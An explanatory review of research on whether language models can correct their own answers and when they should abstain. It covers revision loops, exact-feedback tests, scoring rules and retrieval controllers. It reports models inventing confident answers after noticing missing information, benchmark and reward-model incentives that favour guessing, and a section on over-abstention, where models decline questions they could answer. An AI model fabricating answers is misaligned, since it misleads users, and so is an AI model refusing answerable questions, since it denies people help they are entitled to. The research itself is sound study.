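Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems and answers again without being told whether it was right. They allowed up to two rounds of this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

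| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Reitich analysed GPT-4's first drop on GSM8K. The losses on CommonSenseQA were heavy because its wrong options often look relevant, so a model that has to find problems with its choice tends to switch to another. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Other wordings of the review instruction also lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues reason that the first answer is already the model's best response to a well-written question, and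 that an instruction to look for faults adds no information and may pull the model away from that answer.

Newer models do less damage when they revise, but they usually still gain little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists of about ten requirements each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.3%, with a gain of 1.8 points from revising over five turns without feedback, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. However, Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and a few models made noticeable gains on the law questions, so "cannot" is too strong for recent models.

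In *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), three small models rewrote their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks over ten rounds. In half of the 144 sequences, the model saw only its previous answer. In the other half, it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup. DeVilling measured the edit distance between successive versions, roughly the share of the text that changed. Without a check, this distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 by the sixth and seventh. With a check, it rebounded by 28%, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

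These figures measure how much the text changed, not whether it improved. A model should also stop changing an answer that is already right. DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without a check, which supports the sceptical reading. But the paper reports no gain in accuracy from the check, so the rebound may mean only that the models worked the new material into their text. In *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, a summary of the experiment, DeVilling accepts that models can correct themselves when they have access to something outside the text.

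### Gains that depended on the answer key

Huang and colleagues traced several early successes to oracle labels, meaning that the program compared each answer with the answer key and revised only the wrong ones. Revising this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, which a system in real use doesn't have, revision lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 41.8%. The key reduces the false alarm rate to zero, so revision cannot spoil a right answer, and even replacing the wrong answers with random guesses would raise the score.

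Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, show how easily the same mistake can occur. They first concluded that revision helped, then reversed that conclusion after rescoring the same outputs. Their task was visual grounding, which here means finding the object in a picture that matches a phrase. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, predicts a box around the object. The system then draws the box on the picture, shows it to the model and asks for a correction. It does this twice. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

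Tripathy and Krishnan trained the model on examples of corrections, then made a second version by training it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded final boxes close to the true one. They tested both on 505 pictures. The original scoring kept whichever of the three boxes was closest to the true one, which again requires the answer key. The table compares that scoring with rules a real system could use. Confidence is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the drawn box is correct.

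| Box that counts as the answer | Trained on corrections | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First box, no revision | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| Last box | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| Box at which movement becomes small | 0.685 | 0.756 |
| First box with confidence of at least 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.756 |
| Box with the highest confidence | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| Box closest to the true one | 0.820 | 0.820 |

Every usable rule that involved revision did worse than keeping the first box. The model often produced a better box at some point but could not identify it. Its confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the actual overlap and averaged about 0.40, even though most boxes were correct. Reinforcement learning reduced the losses mainly by training the model to keep its box unchanged. The study covers one small model and two rounds of revision, so the exact losses may not carry over to other systems,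 though the scoring error could affect any of them.

Revision can also seem more effective than it is when the first prompt is unclear. In an earlier experiment, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to use all of them was clear only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement clearly in the first prompt raised coverage to 81.8% in a single call, and revising those drafts lowered it to 75.1%.

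Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), asked whether each study of self-correction had started from the best first answer its system could have produced with the same resources. By that standard, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks when prompted to give feedback on them. Revision worked well where reliable outside feedback was available, such as test results for code. It also worked after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples, and on a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately.

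The same standard applies to some of the evidence for search. Kamoi and colleagues point out that RARR searched only after the model had written its draft, although it could have searched first. Its results can therefore show that the final text is better than that draft, but not that it is better than the best draft the model could have written. Li and Flanigan's results support this point, since correction added little when the model already had the documents.

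Huang and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning. They suggest that models may do better at revising for style or safety because they can often recognise an inappropriate response. Kamoi and colleagues object that studies of harmful text often did not ask for a harmless answer in the first prompt. Some of the reported benefit may therefore come from adding that instruction rather than from revision.

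### Revision compared with a second attempt

A revised answer is also a second attempt. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, a second attempt can differ from the first even if the model has corrected nothing. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly every time it tries. Its first attempt leaves about 300 wrong answers. If it answers again without seeing that attempt, about 210 of the 300 become right, a fix rate of 70%. But about 210 of the 700 right answers become wrong, so accuracy stays at about 70%. Researchers can therefore credit revision with a repair only if they show that a fresh attempt would have done worse.

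Extra attempts can also raise accuracy without any criticism. If the same model answers each question three times, at least two answers are right 78.4% of the time, provided that the attempts are independent. Taking the most common answer is known as self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT commented on one another's solutions to the GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used nine responses raised this to 83.0%, while a simple vote among the same number of responses reached 88.2%.

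In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for models that revise their own answers. They had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, take each test a second time, with or without seeing their first answers, and repeated both conditions ten times. In one test, MalAlgoQA, the models chose which of four rationales best explained a given answer to a mathematics question. In another, they predicted the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. In a third, TISER, they answered questions about the order of events in a passage.

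They also measured how much each revision moved the model towards the right answer. If p₁ is the share of runs that give the right answer at first and p₂ the share after revision, the information gain in bits is

ΔI = log₂(p₂ / p₁).

A rise from four right answers in ten runs to eight is a gain of one bit, no change is zero, and a fall is negative. For ratings, the researchers used half the base-2 logarithm of the first mean squared error divided by the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rose from 1.594 to 2.058, a loss of about 0.18 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure adds no evidence beyond the accuracy and error figures, but it puts both kinds of task on one scale.

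The gain was close to zero on MalAlgoQA and negative for all five models on film ratings, where revision increased the squared error by 5% to 29%. Revision was also significantly worse than a fresh attempt for every model on the ratings. On the other two tests, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. Both exceptions involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 2.0 points lower with revision than with a fresh attempt on MalAlgoQA and 1.8 points higher on TISER. The TISER result contradicts the paper's statement that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt. Two later models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on MalAlgoQA when they revised.

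Part of the harm to the ratings came from the instruction to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. Instructing the model to revise only after finding a specific error reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model cannot become less uncertain about the answer without outside information. That explanation is incomplete, because their human participants improved without any. Crowdworkers who followed the same procedure raised their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA from 83.0% to 88.0% and cut their squared error on the ratings by 18%. They had more room to improve on the ratings, because their first attempts were worse than those of any model. Still, rereading a question can reveal something missed the first time, though the models seldom benefited in this way.

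### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A model may fail to improve its answers because it doesn't detect the errors or because it detects them but can't repair them. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. On the ratings, they changed wrong answers only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, so they had little ability to detect errors there.

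Tao and colleagues then removed the need for detection on MalAlgoQA by telling each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, so the signal almost eliminated the damage from revision. They repaired wrong answers much less reliably. A random guess among the three remaining options would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but GPT-4o corrected only 33.4%, Mistral Large 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%.

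A simple program would have done better than the weaker revisers. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6% with the signal. A program that kept the model's right answers and replaced each wrong one with a random choice among the other three options would have reached about 83%. For such a model, nearly all of the signal's value is in identifying which answers to keep.

More detailed feedback helps, but models still don't make full use of it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write the feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. A filter hid the final answer, and the model under test had up to ten attempts. On AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts, after which accuracy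 levelled off. On AIME, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The shortfall was smaller on some other tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was 3% to 8%, and both Claude models came close to a perfect score on multiplying five-digit numbers.

The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended thinking, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude not following clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. On multiple-choice tests, models often returned to one or two options after learning that they were wrong, although trying each option in turn would eventually have produced the right one. Generating 25 answers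 and discarding those already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

### Exact feedback

Even feedback written with the answer in hand can be vague or mistaken. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using tasks that a program can check completely. They gave 19 systems 480 cases in each of three families:

- exact-length tasks require a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and the inclusion of certain words or phrases;
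- lexical tasks require particular words to appear, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence;
- compositional tasks require a set number of sentences, and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

After every draft, the program lists all the faults. For an exact-length task, it reports the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any required phrase that is missing. The model can revise up to eight times, and the rules used to find faults also determine whether it has succeeded. The detection rate is therefore 100% and the false alarm rate is zero, so any remaining failure comes from the revision.

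Average success across the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table shows the percentage of exact-length tasks that each of six systems had completed by each stage.

| System | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
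| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The systems performed similarly at first but very differently after revision. To rule out differences in the first drafts as the cause, the researchers had several models revise the same drafts. When revising Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases, while Qwen3 14B itself succeeded in 15.8%.

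A further test held the draft fixed and varied how many words models were asked to add or remove. Some models changed the length in the right direction but by the wrong amount. For example, Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. Other models barely responded to the request. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for requests ranging from removing ten words to adding twenty.

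Between 79% and 90% of failed attempts, depending on the family, also included a draft identical to an earlier one. For exact-length tasks where Llama 3.1 8B had begun to repeat itself, deleting the earlier conversation made the next draft 42 percentage points more likely to be new, but final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. When the researchers continued 144 failed attempts for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded.

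The exact-feedback study shows that a perfect verifier is not enough to make a loop reliable, but it is better evidence about following precise instructions than about correcting facts. Counting words is an unusual skill, and a model that cannot trim a paragraph to 200 words may still be able to replace a wrong date. Most of the models that Pagadala and colleagues tested could correct a factual error once they had a passage with the answer.

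### Missing evidence or weak revisers

Defenders of revision can reply that these results count only against revision without new evidence, or by models too weak to use it. Many of the results fit that description. The models in Huang and colleagues' main experiments had only their own drafts to work from, and a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can act on exact feedback almost every time.

Lee and colleagues provide the best support for this reply. In a second condition, they told each model which checklist requirements it had missed. By the fifth turn, Claude Opus 4.1 had gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%, and most of the large models scored above 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. Since unguided revision produced only tiny gains, these results suggest that the main difficulty for large models is identifying what to fix. However, this feedback was unusually helpful. The researchers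 derived most of the checklists from reference answers and graded the models on the same items, so naming a missed requirement could reveal part of what to write.

Weak revisers are also hard to identify in advance. Size is a poor guide, because Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% across the exact-feedback tasks, ahead of the 70B version at 72.6% and Qwen3 32B at 56.0%. It also beat Qwen3.7 Plus, a 2026 commercial system, which averaged 69.0%. If "weak" just means bad at revising, the reply is true by definition. Anyone building a loop would have to test the reviser on the kind of correction it will make.

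The reply does not adequately answer *Feedback Friction*. The feedback in that study contained new and mostly accurate information, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was a strong model when the study appeared in 2025. Later models may do better, as the exact-feedback results suggest, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues could not identify why errors persisted. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained which errors remained, and different models kept getting different questions wrong.

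Missing evidence cannot explain one result from the visual grounding study either. Tripathy and Krishnan replaced the model's own box on the picture with the true one and asked for a revision. This rescued only 14% to 18% of the model's initial misses, compared with 11% to 13% when the picture showed its own box. A deliberately misplaced box did affect the answer. Compared with the model's own box, it lowered the average overlap with the true box from 0.63 to 0.55 for the version trained only on corrections, and from 0.67 to 0.61 for the one with reinforcement learning. The low rescue rate may be due to the model's small size or to the set-up. The model wasn't told that the new box was correct, its earlier text still gave different coordinates, and it was given the standard instruction to find errors in whatever box it saw.

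## The case for abstaining when evidence is insufficient

Some questions can't be answered by searching or revising. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. No web page lists that dog's weight, and a revised dose would be as much a guess as the first. A good system would ask for the weight, or at least decline to name a dose.

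Abstaining also makes sense when an answer can be found but the system has failed to find it. The user then knows the answer is missing and can look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer looks like a right one and gives them no reason to keep looking. Abstaining is also easier than repairing a draft, because the system must still detect that the draft lacks support but doesn't have to write a better one, which many models failed to do even with exact feedback.

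### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs c points. If a draft has probability p of being right, the expected score for releasing it is

p − (1 − p)·c = p·(1 + c) − c.

Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer only if

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, and the threshold is 0.5. A draft with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2, so the system should release it. With c = 4, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the same draft has an expected score of −1, so the system should abstain. A draft with a 90% chance of being right would score 0.5 on average and would still be worth releasing. The threshold was also 0.8 in the earlier example, with penalties of 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, because there too the gap in score between an error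 and an abstention was four times the gap between an abstention and a correct answer.

C. K. Chow developed the rule for machines that read printed characters and could reject uncertain ones. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that rejecting the cases least likely to be right gives the fewest errors for any given number of rejections. The result assumes that the machine has the correct probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

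The value of c depends on how the answer will be used. For a pub quiz it might be close to zero, while for a drug dose it should be far above 4. A single threshold for every question will therefore be too cautious for some users and too lax for others.

### Why models learn to guess

The usual scoring of language models sets c to zero, which lowers the threshold to zero and rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because an abstention always scores 0, while at least one answer has some chance of scoring 1.

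A model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| What the model does when unsure | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −80 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The guesser wins by four points on an ordinary leaderboard, even though more than a third of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

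Human preferences can push in the same direction. Developers often train a language model to maximise its score from a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a response. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model picks up this bias. The language model can then earn a higher reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting that it doesn't know.

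Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty comes from solving the rule above for the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Several exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

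Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check how a model adjusts its caution. As t rises, a well-behaved model would answer fewer questions, and a larger share of its answers would be right. If the threshold were secret, no imperfect model could be best for every penalty, and developers would argue about which penalty was fair. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

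The mathematics is hard to dispute. The claim that test scoring explains why hallucinations persist is less well supported, because the paper doesn't train models under different scoring rules and compare them.

### How well models abstain unaided

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training or leave out essential information. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question.

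The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences in recall between models mean little.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed recall on average, although larger models are usually much more accurate.

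Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. With more room to reason, one of the two, s1.1, became more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

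The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, reduced it. This fits the argument about incentives, since such a reward resembles a test with c = 0, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effects of the rest of that stage.

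The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. Later work has examined why smaller models fail to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but don't abstain when it can't. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a problem that asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the price per minute only for the minutes after the sixteenth. Reasoning models often note within a few sentences that the opening rate is missing, then invent one and state an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

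A simple instruction restores much of a model's lost willingness to abstain. Li and Gu used a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable from the information given and to abstain if it wasn't. Qwen3-4B's success on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while its success on answerable ones barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a suitable instruction helped, without causing many more needless abstentions. So a good part of the problem is that models answer even when they have detected that information is missing. Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether they answer or abstain, as the experiments with confidently stated errors showed.

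A controller could use the doubts a model expresses in its reasoning, but they are only a rough guide to whether the final answer is wrong. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also counted more abstentions on questions the model should have answered. The effect was strongest for models like s1.1, whose developers had trained them to question their own work at length.

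Comparing models on abstention requires care with the measure. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false. It is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

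The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct answer. Users also need to know how often it lacks the answer. Suppose model X gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2, for a hallucination rate of 80%. Model Y gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48, for a rate of 20%. Y abstains on a much larger share of the questions it doesn't get right, but it gives more false answers than X, and a larger share of its answers are false (23% against 8%). With a penalty of c = 4 points per wrong answer, X scores 58 points and Y scores −8.

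### Searching again or declining

A system with a search engine can also look for more evidence when a draft falls below the threshold. Whether it should search or abstain depends on why the draft is weak. *Sufficient Context* (2024) assesses the evidence separately from the answer. It uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved documents are enough to infer the answer to the question, then sorts responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations.

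Checking whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question makes it easier to locate a failure. If the documents were sufficient and the answer was wrong, the generator misused them, and another search may not help. If they were insufficient, the system should have searched again or abstained. The check doesn't require the correct answer, so a deployed system can run it before replying.

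*BELIEFRAG*, Pu's controller from September 2026, uses the distinction to choose an action. The same low confidence can result from a missing fact, conflicting passages or poor sources, and each needs a different response. Its rules for answering, searching and abstaining, outlined earlier, cover six actions.

| Action | When the controller uses it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The passages conflict or look unreliable | It removes the weak ones, then rewrites the query and searches for replacements |
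| Answer | The estimated chance of a correct answer is at least 0.50 | The generator answers |
| Retrieve | That chance is too low, but another search could plausibly raise it enough | It searches again |
| Rewrite | Another search is worthwhile, but the last one found little that was new | It rewords the query first |
| Stop | The evidence is insufficient and another search is unlikely to help | The generator gives its best answer anyway |
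| Abstain | The evidence is inadequate and no useful search remains | The system gives no answer |

Low confidence alone doesn't justify abstaining, because the system may just not have searched enough. The controller estimates the value of one more search from the number of searches so far, how much new material the last one found and how close the evidence already is to sufficient. In the payphone problem, a good estimate would be close to zero from the start. For an obscure date that probably appears in some archive, the estimate might stay above the controller's minimum of 0.10 for several rounds.

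The controller's 0.50 threshold for answering is right under the rule derived above when c = 1. If an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be 0.80, and the controller would search or abstain more often. The 0.10 threshold implies that the burden of one search is about a tenth of the benefit of making a question answerable.

Stopping and abstaining are less clearly separated. Pu's main table of rules gives both actions the same condition, although stopping produces an answer and abstaining doesn't. The main evaluation also offers little incentive to abstain, because it scores answers by their word overlap with a reference. An abstention scores zero, but a poor guess may score higher. Kalai and colleagues criticise this incentive to guess, which here applies to a system designed to abstain when appropriate. Pu reports that the system gave better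 answers than a fixed schedule of searches, but the main results don't show how often its abstentions were justified.

The estimate behind the answer threshold is useful. When Pu shuffled the estimates between comparable cases, the controller's accuracy on questions that require several facts fell from 68.5% to 65.0%, and it searched more often. The estimate is less reliable on unfamiliar sources. Pu measured how often it ranked a case that the generator would answer correctly above one that the generator wouldn't. The rate was 77.5% for Wikipedia passages and 65.1% for web snippets, compared with 50% by chance.

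False evidence is even harder to handle. When Pu replaced 80% of the passages with irrelevant ones, accuracy was only three points lower than with clean evidence. When the passages coherently supported a wrong answer, the system gave that answer on 25% of questions and the correct one on only 30%. The other methods tested gave the wrong answer that the passages supported on 35% to 41% of questions. A confidence threshold can't prevent this kind of error if the false passages also raise the system's confidence in its answer.

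Dong, Lin and Ding (April 2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, leave abstention until the end. Their system labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and adds all three kinds to a pool. After each round, a language model assesses whether the pool can answer the question. If it can, the system stops early and answers. Otherwise, the model lists what is missing, where the evidence conflicts and which lines of search have found nothing useful, then uses the list to write the next query.

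The system considers abstaining only when the rounds run out. It declines to answer if important parts of the question still lack support, the newest documents are mostly unhelpful and the searches keep reaching the same dead ends. Waiting this long gives the system more chances to find an obscure fact, but on a question with no answer it will go through every round, five or six in the experiments, before abstaining. Pu's controller can abstain sooner, but if its estimate is wrong, it may miss an answer that the next search would have found. Dong and colleagues also score only the answers, by how well they match a reference, so their results don't show which policy abstains better.

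### Over-abstention

A system can also over-abstain, declining questions it could have answered from the evidence it had. A model that always abstains never makes an error, and training that rewards abstention can push a model some way towards abstaining on everything.

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) present DAC, a method that trains a searcher to gather documents and a generator to either answer from them or abstain. An external check determines whether the documents were sufficient. The generator gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining if they were, but 1 point only for abstaining if they weren't.

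This looks balanced, but abstaining is the easier way to earn the point. Suppose the documents are sufficient with probability s, and the generator would then answer correctly with probability q. Answering earns s·q on average and abstaining earns 1 − s, so answering pays only if

s > 1/(1 + q).

A generator that reads evidence perfectly (q = 1) should answer whenever s is above 0.5, while one that gets a quarter of its answers right (q = 0.25) should abstain unless s is above 0.8. The reward therefore favours abstaining more often early in training, when q is low. Park and colleagues warn that a generator that abstains too readily may never learn to answer from difficult or messy evidence, which would keep q low. Abstaining too readily also deprives the searcher of reward, which it earns only if its documents are sufficient and the generator answers.

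Their remedy is to train the generator on documents that contain sufficient evidence, mixed with irrelevant or loosely related ones. The mix still contains the answer, so training does not reward the generator for abstaining.

A simplified model shows why this should work. Suppose each set of documents has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator answers only when the difficulty is at or below a threshold θ. If every set with sufficient evidence in training has difficulty at most b, raising θ above b gains nothing and makes the generator answer more often from insufficient evidence. The best θ is then at most b, and the generator will decline every set harder than b, including those it could answer. Park and colleagues prove that if training puts enough weight on harder examples that the generator can sometimes answer, every optimal threshold lies above b.

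In Park and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, leaving out the distracting text lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across seven question sets, and by 5.3 points on one that requires combining facts. They had switched abstention off for these tests, so the loss reflects poorer answers rather than declined questions. During training, the generator without the distracting text also abstained more often when it should have answered.

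The remedy addresses only irrelevant text, not text that contradicts the truth, which Pu's results suggest is much harder to handle. The sufficiency check is also crude because it mostly looks for the correct answer as a string of text in the documents. It can accept a passage that happens to mention the right name and reject one that gives the answer in other words.

Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B to abstain using a single problem, about a payphone, that could not be answered because a price was missing. The model wrote 32 attempts without an instruction to abstain, while a frozen copy that had the instruction assigned probabilities to each next word. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. After ten such updates, success on unanswerable questions, including ones on history and graduate-level science, had risen from 47.0% to 86.1%. When Li and Gu instead trained the model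 on the same problem with the price restored, success was 45.8%, so the model had learned from the missing price and not from the arithmetic.

Training also lowered the model's success rate on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. The training was still worthwhile on this test, where more than half of the questions were unanswerable, but it might not be with a different mix. If a justified abstention counts as much as a correct answer, the training helps only when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. The two-sentence instruction led to a much smaller loss of correct answers, and the trained model beats it only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. For a service whose users mostly ask answerable questions, the instruction alone would be the better choice.

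### A mathematics agent that reports failure

Abstention is especially valuable when answers are hard to check. A flawed proof in research mathematics can take an expert hours to reject, and few people have the knowledge to do it. Google DeepMind designed its mathematics agent Aletheia partly for this reason. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. If the verifier judges a solution correct, the agent outputs it, and if the solution needs minor fixes, it goes to the reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026). The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a set limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit, the agent can report that it has no solution.

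All three parts run on versions of the same model, Gemini, and the verifier works in ordinary language rather than with a formal proof checker. The process is therefore closer to self-correction than to a grounded check, although the agent can search the literature. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that the model could find flaws it had missed while writing, provided the check was separate from the original reasoning. They suggest that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a false conclusion look better supported than it is.

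Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 98.3% on those 29. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with an accuracy above 82%. If that accuracy is the share of its solutions that were right, Aletheia gave wrong solutions to fewer than about 11% of the exercises and no solution to more than 40%. Its hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, would then be below about 21%.

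In February 2026, FirstProof provided a harder test with ten questions from mathematicians' own research. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent on different base models. Both ended without a solution to the same four problems because they either reported "No solution found" or ran out of time. On one of the four, version B had submitted a solution, but a separate checking prompt rejected it.

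Each version offered solutions to the other six problems. The experts judged four of version A's to be correct, one critically flawed and one inadequate. They accepted five of version B's, though two of the seven experts on one problem disagreed, and found that the sixth was based on a misreading of the question. Taking the better solution to each problem gives six correct out of six. But the researchers used their own expertise to choose between the two versions, which an unaided system could not do. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's attempt at the same challenge also relied on people to select the best outputs.

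With c = 1, version A scores 2 points and version B scores 4. With c = 4, A scores −4 and B scores 1, so at that penalty a mathematician would have been better off with no answers from A. Ten problems are too few for a firm estimate, but even after four abstentions, the remaining answers weren't safe to accept. An earlier version of the agent attempted 700 open problems, and The Decoder reports that only 6.5% of its answers were useful.

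## The case for putting correction into training

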